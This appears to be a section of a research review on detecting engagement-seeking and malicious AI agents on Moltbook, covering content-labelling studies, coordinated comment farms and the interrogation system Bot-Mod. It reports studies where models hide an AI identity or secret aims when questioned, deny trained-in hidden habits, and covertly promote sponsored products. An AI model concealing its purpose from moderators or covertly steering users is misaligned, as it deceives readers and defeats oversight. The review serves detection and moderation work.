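| Study | Content labelled | Method | Relevant results | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
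| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | A language model, in two steps | 12.88% manipulative, 1.48% malicious | People reviewed about 400 posts; an expert also reviewed those flagged as malicious |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 394,221 posts and 2,100,589 comments | Similarity to labelled examples | 16.9% promotion, 17.3% manipulative, 7.2% malicious | Two experts labelled the 44,376 example posts |
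| *Agents in the Wild* | 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments | Keywords and text patterns | 15,915 apparent attacks | No human check reported |
| Shekkizhar and Earle | 2,000 comments | A language model | 28.0% spam, 16.7% self-promotion | A second model relabelled 200 |

*When Agents Talk* uses "manipulative" for covert pressure, false authority and urgency meant to steer readers. Some engagement-seeking posts fit this description, but an honest warning in strong language might too. Reviewers disagreed with the model that labelled the posts most often about this label, and 10a Labs cautions that the labels reflect a model's assessment of risk, not verified intent. The reviewers also used their sample to improve the model's instructions. The study gives no false-positive rate, but if the model wrongly labelled only 5% of innocent posts as manipulative, about a third of the posts with that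 label would be innocent.

A few accounts can also make up a large share of such totals. The two accounts behind "Karma for Karma", probably run by the same operator, published 7,179 posts in their two campaigns. If the model flagged all of these as harmful, they account for 17% of the 41,793 posts it flagged.

The study separately sorted posts into 98 themes, but it included only the 4,943 usable posts with more than 50 comments, about 2% of the total, so the themes can't show how popular posts differed from ignored ones. The second-largest theme, with 198 posts, was karma and engagement, which the study describes as criticism of the karma system and its leaderboard. A search for the word "karma" would return posts from both these critics and the agents they were complaining about.

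Zerhoudi and colleagues started with posts that people had labelled, converted them to numbers much as Feng and colleagues did, and grouped each label's examples into 20 clusters. They then gave each new post or comment the label of the nearest cluster. Their description of the method includes no accuracy figure for these new labels.

Texts with similar numbers tend to have similar subjects, so a label may partly reflect the topic. The method labelled 38.27% of items about identity as manipulative, compared with 8.56% of those about technology. Some of that difference may be real, but an agent's sincere worry about losing its memory could also have numbers close to those of an example of emotional manipulation. The promotion label covers announcements and project updates, including honest ones.

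The two studies define "malicious" in nearly the same way, but one applied the label to 7.2% of items and the other to 1.48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and covered a longer period, so both figures could be right. The gap is still a reason not to treat either figure as a measure of how many agents had bad intentions.

Li's labels come closest in name, because one of them, "promotional", explicitly includes engagement-seeking content. But that label also covers marketing and cryptocurrency, so a disclosed product announcement and a post begging for votes would both receive it.

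Shekkizhar and Earle's two models chose the same category for 66.5% of the comments that both labelled. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.557. Both were Claude models, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. The 28% labelled as spam is not an estimate for the whole site, because the researchers chose fixed numbers of comments with high, zero and negative similarity to the posts they replied to.

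### Did adversarial posts really get six times the engagement?

*Agents in the Wild* reports that posts matching its attack patterns scored an average of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for other posts. It concludes that the site rewarded attacks. If so, an agent seeking votes would have had a reason to write attacks, and a high score would be a warning sign.

A few posts may explain the whole difference. The study's averages for other groups of posts imply a total score of about 8.5 million for the site. To fit that total, the two averages above require about 5,600 attack posts with roughly 1.74 million points between them. The site's two highest-scoring posts, both social engineering according to the study, had about 730,700 points each. If the detector counted both as attacks, they supplied 84% of the attack posts' points, and the other attack posts averaged about 50 points, close to the average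 for non-attack posts.

The study doesn't make clear which of the top posts the detector counted as attacks. The detector can't have counted all four of the highest-scoring posts, since together they had 2.77 million points. By comparison, attack posts averaged 8.0 comments and other posts 3.8, a ratio of only 2.1.

The top scores may not represent real votes either. Three of the four posts came from accounts that Li identified as part of a comment farm. *Agents in the Wild* also describes a post with working code that exploits a flaw in Moltbook's vote counting by sending 50 votes at once. That post was both a bug report and instructions for an attack. It shows another weakness of pattern matching, which may not distinguish a warning that quotes an attack from the attack itself.

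### Why detectors of AI writing don't help

A detector of AI-written text estimates whether a language model wrote a post. On a site for agents, language models write most of the sincere posts and most of the engagement-seeking ones, so a positive result is about equally likely for either kind and has a strength close to 1.

On sites built for people, AI writing is somewhat associated with requests for engagement. Wu and colleagues used a detector called EditLens to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for AI writing or editing. Among authors with at least two posts, the fifth with the highest scores asked for comments in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the lowest fifth. Even in the highest fifth, 96.6% of posts did not ask for comments.

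Posts with higher AI-detector scores received more engagement, but the difference almost disappeared when Wu and colleagues held ten features constant, including length, links and requests. A reader can see those features without a detector. The study didn't distinguish agents from people using AI to write.

Penalising AI writing would affect many sincere authors. Average scores were higher in Brazil (0.589), Pakistan (0.519) and India (0.513) than in the United States (0.492), possibly because some authors use AI to write in a second language. Short tips also give the detector too little text. Wu and colleagues left out posts of fewer than 50 words for this reason, and the post about Larder has only 28.

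### Repetition and links

An account's record can reveal a purpose that no single post shows. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), for example, has a model read an account's whole history and look for groups of posts that share an intent. But many accounts have too little history for this. In Li's data, 82% of authors had posted fewer than five times.

Repetition is the easiest pattern to find. Holtz found that 34.1% of early messages on Moltbook were exact duplicates, and that seven texts made up 16.1% of all messages. One advertised a memecoin and appeared 2,050 times. Another, generic praise beginning "this hits different", appeared 1,557 times. Posting the same advertisement in hundreds of unrelated threads is good evidence of promotion. But software can publish a post twice by mistake, and a helpful agent might paste the same correction wherever it finds the same bad advice. Researchers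 need to remove token claims before measuring repetition, since identical claims are normal and aren't aimed at readers.

Rewording is harder to detect. Holtz found that only 0.20% of sampled pairs of unique messages shared more than half of their combined vocabulary, and concluded that agents copied popular texts instead of adapting them. But random pairs would rarely reveal a small campaign. If one operator had posted 1,000 versions of an advertisement among roughly 85,000 unique messages, only about 0.01% of pairs would contain two versions of the advertisement.

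Varied wording is weak evidence of sincerity. Shekkizhar and Earle found that 67.5% of the agents they tested wrote very different comments from one post to the next, even though most comments on the site were generic. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how similar each account's comments were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. Among the ten accounts with the most content labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, similarity ranged from 0.337 to 0.934. A filter for repetitive comments would catch the most repetitive of these accounts but probably miss several others.

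Links are more useful for detecting sellers than for detecting accounts that only want votes, because a seller eventually has to send readers somewhere. But repeated links to the same domain don't prove that an account is selling something. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links and found that 48.4% led to clawhub.ai, where OpenClaw users share skills. An agent that always links there may be recommending a different free skill each time. A moderator should compare full addresses and look for referral codes, then find out who owns the page.

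### Persona and changes over time

On Moltbook, a mismatch between an agent's profile and its posts is almost useless as a sign that the agent is seeking engagement. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community matching their profile. Even if half of all agents were seeking engagement, they would be at most 1.04 times as likely as the other agents to show this mismatch.

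Occasionally an agent states its motive in its profile. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* lists a prominent agent whose description says it is "speedrunning Moltbook karma". The line may be a joke, but readers have good reason to consider it when they judge that agent's popular posts.

An account is also suspicious if it posts harmless material for a while and then starts to promote something. On sites built for people, this can help a spammer get past filters aimed at new accounts. In the closest test on Moltbook, Ayan examined 6,142 agents that published both token operations and ordinary text. Of these, 58% began with token operations. Among the 2,436 active for at least a week, 59.1% moved towards ordinary text over time and 19.0% towards token operations.

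The usual order was therefore the reverse of a quiet start followed by commercial activity. Token claims are not promotion, though, so the result doesn't show how often agents began to advertise later. An honest operator may also build a product months after setting up an agent and then mention it. A change is more suspicious if the account suddenly drops all its earlier subjects and every new post leads to the same page.

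### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

Several records together can reveal what one account's text conceals, as the comment farm in Li's data shows. Four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those Li collected for the initial period. Of their comments with readable timestamps, 99.8% were from 5 February.

A test for repetitive wording would not have flagged the four accounts, because their comments were more varied than usual. Li measured the similarity between comments by the same author, which averaged 0.157 for the four accounts and 0.258 for a sample of other authors. Li suggests that the accounts used a range of prompt templates or had more than one operator.

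The accounts gave themselves away when they commented on the same posts. This happened on 877 posts, where the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds and 75.6% of the gaps were under a minute. Moltbook's agents often comment quickly, so short gaps alone could be a coincidence. But these four took an average of about 12 minutes to reach a new post. If each had arrived independently, with delays following an exponential distribution with that average, the expected share of gaps under a minute would be

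1 − e^(−1/12) ≈ 8%.

The observed share was more than nine times as high. The calculation would be less convincing if most delays were very short and a few very long ones raised the average. Even so, the gaps and the burst of activity on one day are together good evidence that the accounts shared a script or an operator.

The accounts' choice of posts to comment on suggests that they were seeking attention, which common control alone wouldn't establish. Between 97 and 99% of those posts had fewer than ten upvotes, compared with about 60% for ordinary commenting. Li thinks the accounts were trying to be among the first to comment so that more agents would see them. The enormous scores on posts by three of the accounts also suggest an interest in attention, although someone testing the site's weaknesses could have produced the same record.

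The farm's share of comments across the whole site may differ from 32.4%, because Li collected only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments posted over the fourteen days. If the four accounts wrote no comments beyond those collected, their share of the total was about 3.4%. Li reports that their share of collected comments fell to 0.5% after 5 February. But from that date Li mainly collected comments on posts with many replies, and may have missed some of the farm's usual targets.

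Similar comparisons can also flag innocent accounts. *Agents in the Wild* divided time into ten-minute windows and found 160 pairs of agents that were active in mostly the same ones. Two unrelated agents whose heartbeats fire at the same minute would also match. With about 27,000 agents there are more than 370 million possible pairs, so some will match by chance. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation when two agents repeatedly appear on the same obscure posts within seconds of each other.

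### Combining signals

If two signals each have a strength of 3 and occur independently within both sincere and engagement-seeking accounts, a reader can multiply them to get 9. But many signals aren't independent. An account that posts one advertisement fifty times repeats its text, its product and its link, but all three repetitions follow from one decision. If each had a strength of 3, treating them as separate evidence would give 27, when the right figure might be close to 3.

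Li found no significant relationship between content markers, such as promotional wording, and the timing test for human control (P = 0.20). Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04. It may seem that unrelated signals are ideal for combining, since neither repeats the other. But two signals of the same purpose should be related across a whole population, because both become more common when that purpose is present. If a share *s* of accounts is engagement-seeking and the signals are independent within each group, then

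covariance = *s*(1 − *s*)(*a*₁ − *b*₁)(*a*₂ − *b*₂),

where *a* is how often a signal occurs among engagement-seeking accounts and *b* how often it occurs among sincere ones. The covariance is zero only if at least one signal is equally common in both groups, and so reveals nothing about purpose. For example, suppose 30% of accounts are engagement-seeking and each signal occurs in 60% of them and 20% of the others. The correlation between the signals would be about 0.15, well above what Li found.

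Li's two signals therefore probably don't both track engagement-seeking. A post prompted by a person can be sincere, and one published on a timer can be an advertisement, so combining the signals into one suspicion score would confuse who controlled an account with the purpose of its posts. Li also reports that posts by irregular accounts were concentrated in promotional and spam clusters. A few very active spammers could produce that pattern even if irregular accounts were no more likely than others to post spam or promotions.

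The ratings below are rough judgements, because the studies behind them did not know the agents' actual instructions.

| Signal | Strength as evidence of engagement-seeking | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that make other agents vote or follow | Very strong | A security warning quotes the command |
| Direct request for votes or followers | Strong, but its absence means little | A joke, or a request to spread an urgent warning |
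| Profile says the agent wants karma | Strong | A joke |
| Several accounts repeatedly comment on the same obscure posts within seconds | Strong for common control, moderate for purpose | A test of the site, or agents with the same schedule and feed |
| Same product recommended for unrelated problems | Strong for promotion | An openly declared company account |
| Every link leads to one page or carries a referral code | Moderate to strong for promotion | The page is the best documentation, or the author discloses the payment |
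| Same text posted in many unrelated threads | Moderate to strong | A software error or a correction of widespread bad advice; token claims belong in a separate category |
| Ordinary posts followed by sudden promotion | Moderate, but largely untested | The operator has built something new |
| Dramatic story without checkable details | Weak to moderate | A real event, with details left out for privacy |
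| Vague confessional prompt | Weak | The persona file or the site's suggested topics |
| Generic wording | Weak | The model's usual style |
| High score | Weak | Useful content or early visibility |
| Author never replies | Almost none on Moltbook, possibly moderate where authors usually reply | The agent has no instruction to check for replies |
| Posts don't match the persona | Almost none on Moltbook | The profile is only a short tagline |
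| Text appears AI-written | Almost none on a site for agents | A language model writes sincere posts too |

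## Does questioning the agent reveal its purpose?

When a post and the agent's record fit several purposes, a moderator can question the agent. The agent normally has its persona files and standing instructions in its input when it answers, so its answers may reveal something the post did not. But an operator who wants an agent to hide its purpose from readers can also tell it to hide that purpose from moderators.

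### Asking directly

Models very reliably follow instructions to conceal information. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers told three commercial models to keep up a human persona, then gave each model five plain challenges, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each challenge 20 times. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found the same for hidden aims. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a second aim, which they told it to keep confidential. In one task, the model had to arrange travel to a conference while booking only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. When the researchers asked afterwards whether it had a hidden aim, it did not admit to one in any of the four tasks.

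A role can also change a model's answers when nobody has told the model to hide anything. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) put questions about expertise to a range of models. They mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2% when they had one such as neurosurgeon or financial advisor. An agent that leaves out something important may therefore only be keeping to its persona.

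Admissions can be false too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked ordinary models eleven yes-or-no questions about deliberately underperforming in tests. Llama-3.1-8B falsely confessed on six. On a different set of questions about hidden habits, such as favouring itself over rival models, the larger Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed 17.5 to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time. The instructions for an AI auditor in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) warn that a model told it has a goal will make one up, but that the goal is typically generic and changes from one answer to the next. A moderator could therefore test a confession by asking several times in separate conversations and checking whether the agent keeps naming the same specific aim.

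Direct questions can still work if the operator hasn't ordered the agent to hide anything. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, researchers had operators pass their agents a question about how "your human" shapes what they post. User J's promotional agent acknowledged following a fixed strategy. A moderator would learn much more from an admission like this than from a denial.

### The five intents in Bot-Mod

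In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Ali Al-Lawati and colleagues present their system Bot-Mod, which doesn't rely on an agent admitting its purpose. It asks the agent up to three questions and estimates which of five intents best explains the wording of the answers. The examples in the table are invented.

| Intent | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | Taking part in the discussion with no hidden aim | Sharing a backup method that worked |
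| Subtle promotion | Steering readers to something the agent benefits from without appearing to promote it | Recommending Larder without mentioning that the operator sells it |
| Narrative pushing | Promoting an ideological or political position while sounding balanced | Using a story about lost backups to argue against regulating agents |
| Elicitation | Getting others to reveal sensitive information or take some action | Asking agents to post their backup settings, including keys, for comparison |
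| Spam | Irrelevant or unsolicited content, including engagement bait and repeated links | Posting a link about backups in threads about poetry |

Bot-Mod treats every intent except organic contribution as malicious. Organic contribution is the closest intent to sincere advice, but an agent with no hidden aim can still invent the experience behind its tip. Human reviewers settled on the list of intents after a model annotated posts from seven Moltbook communities.

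### The starting estimate

Bot-Mod is meant for posts that have already passed an ordinary filter for harmful content. A moderator model, in most of the tests the small open model Qwen3-8B, reads the post and the name of the community and picks the most likely intent. Bot-Mod then looks up how probable the model considered the first token of each possible label. These probabilities are too extreme to use directly, so it flattens them:

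starting probability ∝ (model's probability)^(1/7.86),

where ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. If the model favours one intent over another by 1,000 to 1, flattening reduces this to about 2.4 to 1. The researchers chose the exponent that best fitted the true intents in their training examples, so the size of the correction shows how overconfident the model was when it judged intent from a post alone. They also mix in a small equal share for every intent so that none starts at zero.

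### Three kinds of question

Each kind of question comes from research on interviewing people. Bot-Mod has four versions of each kind and picks one at random, so an agent can't prepare for the exact wording.

Questioning begins with something about process that the agent is unlikely to expect, such as how it chose where to post and what it did next. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* explains that truthful people can answer such questions from memory, while liars have to invent something on the spot. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed the members of pairs separately. Lying pairs agreed less than truthful pairs, but only on unanticipated questions, and the answers to these allowed researchers to classify 60 to 80% of people correctly. However, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can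 yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, found that such questions did not raise interviewers' accuracy above chance.

Bot-Mod then asks for details that a moderator could check, such as which links the agent has shared and in which threads. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found that truthful people gave more verifiable details than liars, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen truthful person would give more such details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time.

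Finally, Bot-Mod confidently states that the agent is serving a goal outside the conversation and invites it to correct this. The idea comes from Hanns Scharff, a Second World War interrogator whose friendly conversations led prisoners to reveal information without realising it. Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, concludes from later experiments that his technique effectively elicits information. Bot-Mod uses the confident claim but little of the friendliness, and its version reads more like an accusation.

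The research on people may not explain why any of these questions would work on agents. An innocent agent usually has no memory of writing a post, so it may have to make up an account of its process, as a dishonest one does. The agents in Bot-Mod's tests also had hardly any posting history, which left them few real links or threads to name. This may be why dropping the request for checkable details made almost no difference to the results, while dropping either of the other kinds of question made them clearly worse. Bot-Mod scores only the wording of the answer, but a moderator of a real site could also compare the details with the site's records.

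### How an answer changes the estimate

To score an answer, Bot-Mod gives the moderator model a prompt describing an agent with one of the five intents, followed by the post and the question. It then measures the probability the model assigns to each token of the agent's answer, and repeats this for the other four intents. The moderator model generates no text at this stage and doesn't judge whether the answer sounds honest.

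Some of the five descriptions make almost any answer look probable. Bot-Mod corrects for this by subtracting a typical score, which the researchers estimated by pairing training answers with the wrong posts. The centred score is therefore

centred score = average log-probability per token − typical average for that intent and kind of question.

It updates the estimate with the formula

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(15.4 × centred score).

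This extends the earlier rule for weighing signals to five possible intents. Suppose Bot-Mod starts with a probability of 0.60 for organic contribution, 0.25 for subtle promotion and 0.15 for the other three intents together. The table gives the centred scores for the agent's first answer.

| Intent | Before | Centred score | Multiplier | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.735 | 0.441 | 0.39 |
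| Subtle promotion | 0.25 | +0.05 | 2.160 | 0.540 | 0.48 |
| Other three | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 1.131, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The four malicious intents now have a combined probability of 0.61. Bot-Mod flags an agent when this figure is at least 0.5, so it would flag this one if the questioning ended here. But it stops early only when the probability of either malicious or organic intent reaches 0.98, so it asks another question. Two more answers with the same scores would raise the probability of malicious intent to about 0.92. That is still below 0.98, but Bot-Mod would have used up its three questions, so it would stop there and flag the agent because 0.92 is above 0.5.

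The weight of 15.4 keeps a long answer from counting for too much. In effect, Bot-Mod treats each answer as about 15 independent tokens, however long it is. If it treated every token in a 200-token answer as independent evidence, the scores above would multiply the odds of promotion over organic contribution by e^(200 × 0.07), or about 1.2 million. With the weight, they multiply the odds by about 2.9.

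Most agents in the tests had to answer all three questions. Only 10% of cases from familiar communities ended sooner, and each case took about 18 calls to the moderator model. Lowering the stopping level from 0.98 to 0.90 reduced the average number of questions from 2.85 to 1.81. Bot-Mod then separated malicious agents from innocent ones about as well as before, but it was worse at naming the malicious intent.

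### How well it worked

The researchers tested Bot-Mod on their Molt-Intent dataset. GPT-5 wrote instructions for synthetic agents, including orders to pursue any malicious aim covertly, and GPT-5.1 checked that the instructions matched the intended purpose. Three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) played these agents. They wrote new posts for Moltbook's communities, replied to real posts there, and later answered Bot-Mod's questions under the same instructions. One test used the seven communities that also supplied the training examples, and another used six new ones, including art, politics and travel.

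The main measure combines two F1 scores. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most true cases and raises few false alarms. One score covers the decision between malicious and organic, and the other covers the choice of intent among the malicious agents that the system caught:

combined score = (F1 for malicious or organic)^0.7 × (F1 for type of intent)^0.3.

The table compares Bot-Mod with several alternatives. All use Qwen3-8B except BERT, an older kind of language model that the researchers trained on their examples.

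| Method | Combined score, familiar communities | Combined score, new communities | Innocent cases flagged, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 0.684 | 9.1% / 7.0% |
| Bot-Mod's starting estimate, from the post alone | 0.610 | 0.604 | 6.6% / 12.2% |
| Asking the model once to label the post | 0.601 | 0.600 | 5.5% / 9.2% |
| BERT, from the post alone | 0.591 | 0.519 | 9.6% / 8.9% |
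| AI judge that reads Bot-Mod's questions and the answers | 0.655 | 0.661 | 14.0% / 15.4% |
| AgentXposed | 0.500 | 0.492 | 23.9% / 25.4% |

Questioning clearly added information that the posts did not contain. The choice of questions also mattered, since random questions left the score close to the starting estimate. When the model judged the post alone, taking the majority of eleven answers barely changed the score, and asking it to reason step by step or criticise its own label lowered the score.

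Questioning helped most with comments, which were less than half as long as posts. In familiar communities, it raised the combined score by 0.177 for comments and 0.085 for posts. This suggests it would help most with short tips, where a reader has little text to judge. But comments also produced most of the false alarms. Bot-Mod flagged 14.6% of innocent agents' comments and 3.6% of their posts.

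The AI judge's results show that questioning depends heavily on how well the answers are read. The judge received the same answers as Bot-Mod but interpreted them itself. On new communities, the difference between their combined scores was within the margin of error. The judge caught more malicious agents there (69.9% compared with 58.2%), but it flagged more than twice as many innocent ones. Agents instructed to appear innocent under questioning did not escape Bot-Mod more often.

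The margins of error are probably too narrow, because the researchers calculated them by resampling individual cases, and cases with the same instructions are not independent. Judging by the number of cases, the familiar-community test used 315 sets of instructions, each producing six cases (a post and a comment from each of three models). The advantage over the starting estimate is large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion, but smaller differences in the table are less certain.

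### Why AgentXposed did worse

AgentXposed also questions agents, but looks for changes in their apparent personality. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, designed it to find a saboteur in a team of agents working on a shared task. A model rates each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, one of which is honesty and humility. It then asks increasingly pointed questions based on a police interrogation method called the Reid technique, and updates the ratings after each answer. AgentXposed treats an agent as suspicious if its ratings change by more than 1 point on average.

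In Xie and colleagues' own tests, AgentXposed had F1 scores of about 0.65 to 0.81 for four kinds of hidden sabotage. In Molt-Intent, it scored only 0.53 for separating malicious from organic cases on familiar communities. Flagging every case would have scored 0.61, because 43% of them were malicious.

The difference in setting may explain much of this. In a team, AgentXposed can observe an agent over a whole discussion and compare it with the other agents, but on Molt-Intent its initial assessment had to rely on one post or comment. A change in personality is also a doubtful sign of a hidden purpose. An agent with standing instructions to sell a product could answer every question in the same helpful tone, while an innocent one might become defensive when a moderator accused it.

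### A test on simulated scammers

The researchers also tested Bot-Mod on SE-VSim, a set of simulated LinkedIn conversations in which an agent poses as a recruiter, journalist or funding officer to extract personal, financial or business information. They kept the settings from Molt-Intent and asked Bot-Mod only to separate attackers from innocent agents. Bot-Mod's F1 score was 0.867, compared with 0.795 for AgentXposed and 0.771 for asking the model to label the message.

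This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to Moltbook. However, the researchers had to reconstruct the agents' instructions from the original paper, and they had the same three small models play the attackers. Trying to extract information also resembles elicitation, which was already on Bot-Mod's list. The result does little to show whether Bot-Mod could recognise agents that give advice to win votes.

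### Engagement bait is the weak point

The category closest to attention-seeking is spam, which Bot-Mod defines to include engagement bait. Bot-Mod performed poorly on it, labelling only 30% of spam agents correctly in familiar communities and 21% in new ones. It mostly mistook the others for organic contributors or subtle promoters. The supposed promoters still counted as malicious, so Bot-Mod caught more spam agents than these percentages suggest, but it got their purpose wrong. None of the main alternatives labelled more than 7% of spam agents correctly.

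The dataset contributed to the problem. The AI judge that checked the synthetic agents required each one to suit its community. Spam is defined as content unrelated to the community, so the judge rejected most spam agents. Only three of the 189 sets of training instructions were for spam. The researchers later added more, but only to the tests, where the figures of 30% and 21% are based on only about 35 and 48 sets of instructions.

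Spam agents' answers moved the estimate toward the true intent more than any other agents' answers did. This suggests that much of the error came from the starting estimate. A spam agent trying to sound helpful can write a post that looks organic, and three answers may not be enough to correct the starting estimate.

Even with better calibration, Bot-Mod wouldn't be a test for engagement-seeking. Its spam score is based on a hypothetical agent that repeatedly posts "largely irrelevant offers", but an agent that asks "Who else is still running at 3am?" to collect replies isn't offering anything. An agent that posts relevant, accurate backup tips to earn karma fits Bot-Mod's list of intents even less well. It isn't spam, because its content suits the community, or organic, because it has an outside objective. Bot-Mod would have to assign it to whichever intent best explained its answers.

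One remedy would be to add karma-seeking as a sixth intent, with its own description and enough training examples. Al-Lawati and colleagues did not test this. The new category would make intents harder to tell apart, because a karma-seeking agent and a helpful one may give very similar answers about a useful tip.

Bot-Mod also has no way to represent mixed motives. An operator who built a good tool can want both to promote it and to help the agents who use it. In the worked example, Bot-Mod assigns 0.48 to promotion and 0.39 to organic contribution after its first question, but these figures express uncertainty about which single intent is true, not a mix of the two.

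### How often a flag would be right

Bot-Mod caught 67.2% of malicious cases on familiar communities and flagged 9.1% of innocent ones. What a flag means in practice depends on how common malicious agents are. If a share *b* of agents is malicious, then

share of flags that are right = 0.672*b* ÷ [0.672*b* + 0.091(1 − *b*)].

Suppose a moderator uses Bot-Mod to question 1,000 agents, 200 of them malicious. Bot-Mod would flag about 134 of the malicious agents and 73 of the 800 innocent ones, so about 65% of its flags would be right. If only 50 of the 1,000 were malicious, it would flag about 34 of them and 86 of the 950 innocent agents, and only 28% of its flags would be right.

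The researchers' F1 scores and false-positive rates imply that Bot-Mod caught about 67% of malicious agents from posts and about the same share from comments, so the difference between the two comes from false alarms.

| Share of agents that are malicious | Flags that are right, overall | From a post | From a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (the test itself) | 85% | 94% | 78% |
| One in five | 65% | 83% | 53% |
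| One in twenty | 28% | 50% | 19% |

The share of malicious agents on Moltbook is unknown. *When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but that figure counts posts, and a few accounts published a large part of them. It also includes toxic posts, which an ordinary filter might remove before they reached Bot-Mod. The share of malicious agents among those that Bot-Mod questions could therefore be well below 18%.

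False alarms also depend heavily on the moderator model. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B with Mistral-7B and recalibrated, the combined score on familiar communities hardly changed, but the share of innocent cases flagged rose to 34.7%. If one agent in five were malicious, at most 42% of that version's flags would be right, even if it caught every malicious agent. Anyone who chose a moderator model by the combined score alone could easily miss the rise in false alarms.

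A site could reduce the harm by having a person review most flags. Bot-Mod reached its confidence level of 0.98 in about a fifth of cases and was right in 93% of those. In the rest, it was right 77% of the time on familiar communities and 73% on new ones. An automatic penalty would be easier to justify in the confident cases, though their accuracy would also need checking on a site with fewer malicious agents.

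### Questioning agents on a real site

Real agents differ from the synthetic ones in ways that could make questioning either easier or harder. Each malicious agent in Molt-Intent had one clear aim written in its instructions, and it still had those instructions when it answered. A real operator might instead order a single promotional post in a chat. If the agent later answered a moderator in a run that didn't include that chat, it could deny any commercial purpose without having access to the operator's request.

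The models' capability also matters. The tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but Moltbook agents can run on far more capable ones, such as the Claude Opus 4.7 that Wilson and colleagues used. A more capable agent might be better at answering as an innocent one would, but a more capable moderator might also be better at telling the difference, so it is unclear whether the agent or the moderator would gain more.

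Bot-Mod depends on answers that many innocent agents might not give. One of the agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook had rules to avoid anything that seemed adversarial and to "disengage" if another agent challenged it. Bot-Mod's confident claim about a hidden goal could trigger those rules. Agents that check the site every 30 minutes might also need an hour or more to answer three questions one at a time. A platform could make answers a condition of posting, but an ordinary reader who asks in a comment can't require a reply. Since most authors on Moltbook never return to their threads, the reader could learn very little from silence.

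An aim that comes from training may be harder to uncover than one in a prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute trained models to have hidden habits and to deny them. For one lie detector, they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and examined its internal activity as it answered. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 (0.5 is chance) when a model was only instructed to hide what it believed about a user's gender, but a median of 0.65 across the models trained to hide something. A detector based on answers to unrelated questions fell to 0.50 on the trained models, though it had also failed when the gender secret was only in the prompt.

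The best detector, with an accuracy of 0.82, was an AI judge that read the models' private reasoning. The researchers caution that this result is partly an artefact of selecting examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A moderator of a social site would usually see neither the reasoning nor the internal activity of someone else's agent. Bot-Mod requires neither, but it was not tested on aims that came from training.

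### Training models to admit their aims

Developers may be able to make direct questions much more useful. Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives. After this training, the model nearly always admitted its hidden objective when asked, even though it had been told to keep it confidential. The F1 score rose from 0 to 0.98, and when the model had no hidden objective, it falsely confessed to one in at most 1% of cases.

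Multiple-choice questions with full statements as options worked better than open ones. The model revealed more when the researchers started with one of these and then asked for details. When they opened with a question like "What is your secret objective?", it more often denied having one or refused to answer. Depending on the task, the full sequence of questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden aim. The training did not make the model less likely to carry out that aim, so it would help a moderator only if someone questioned the model.

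OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related method that OpenAI has tried, in which the model writes a separate confession after its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so the model loses nothing by admitting that it cut corners. OpenAI reports that when confessions fail, it is usually because the model is confused about what it did, not because it is trying to mislead. Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* notes that GPT-5 became much more likely to admit to breaking its policy after the researchers applied the method to it.

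A confession about broken rules may not reveal why an agent gives advice. An agent that promotes Larder because its operator told it to has followed its instructions, so it might have nothing to confess unless a policy required it to disclose the operator's interest. Moderators also can't retrain the models behind other people's agents, so they would have to rely on developers to train models to answer honestly. An operator could still switch to an open model without that training.

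### When readers ask the questions

People who talk with an agent rarely notice a hidden commercial purpose. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the agent to promote these books and hide that it was doing so, 40.7% of participants chose one, about twice the share expected by chance. Only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. Nobody had warned these participants to look for a motive, so determined questioning might have revealed more.

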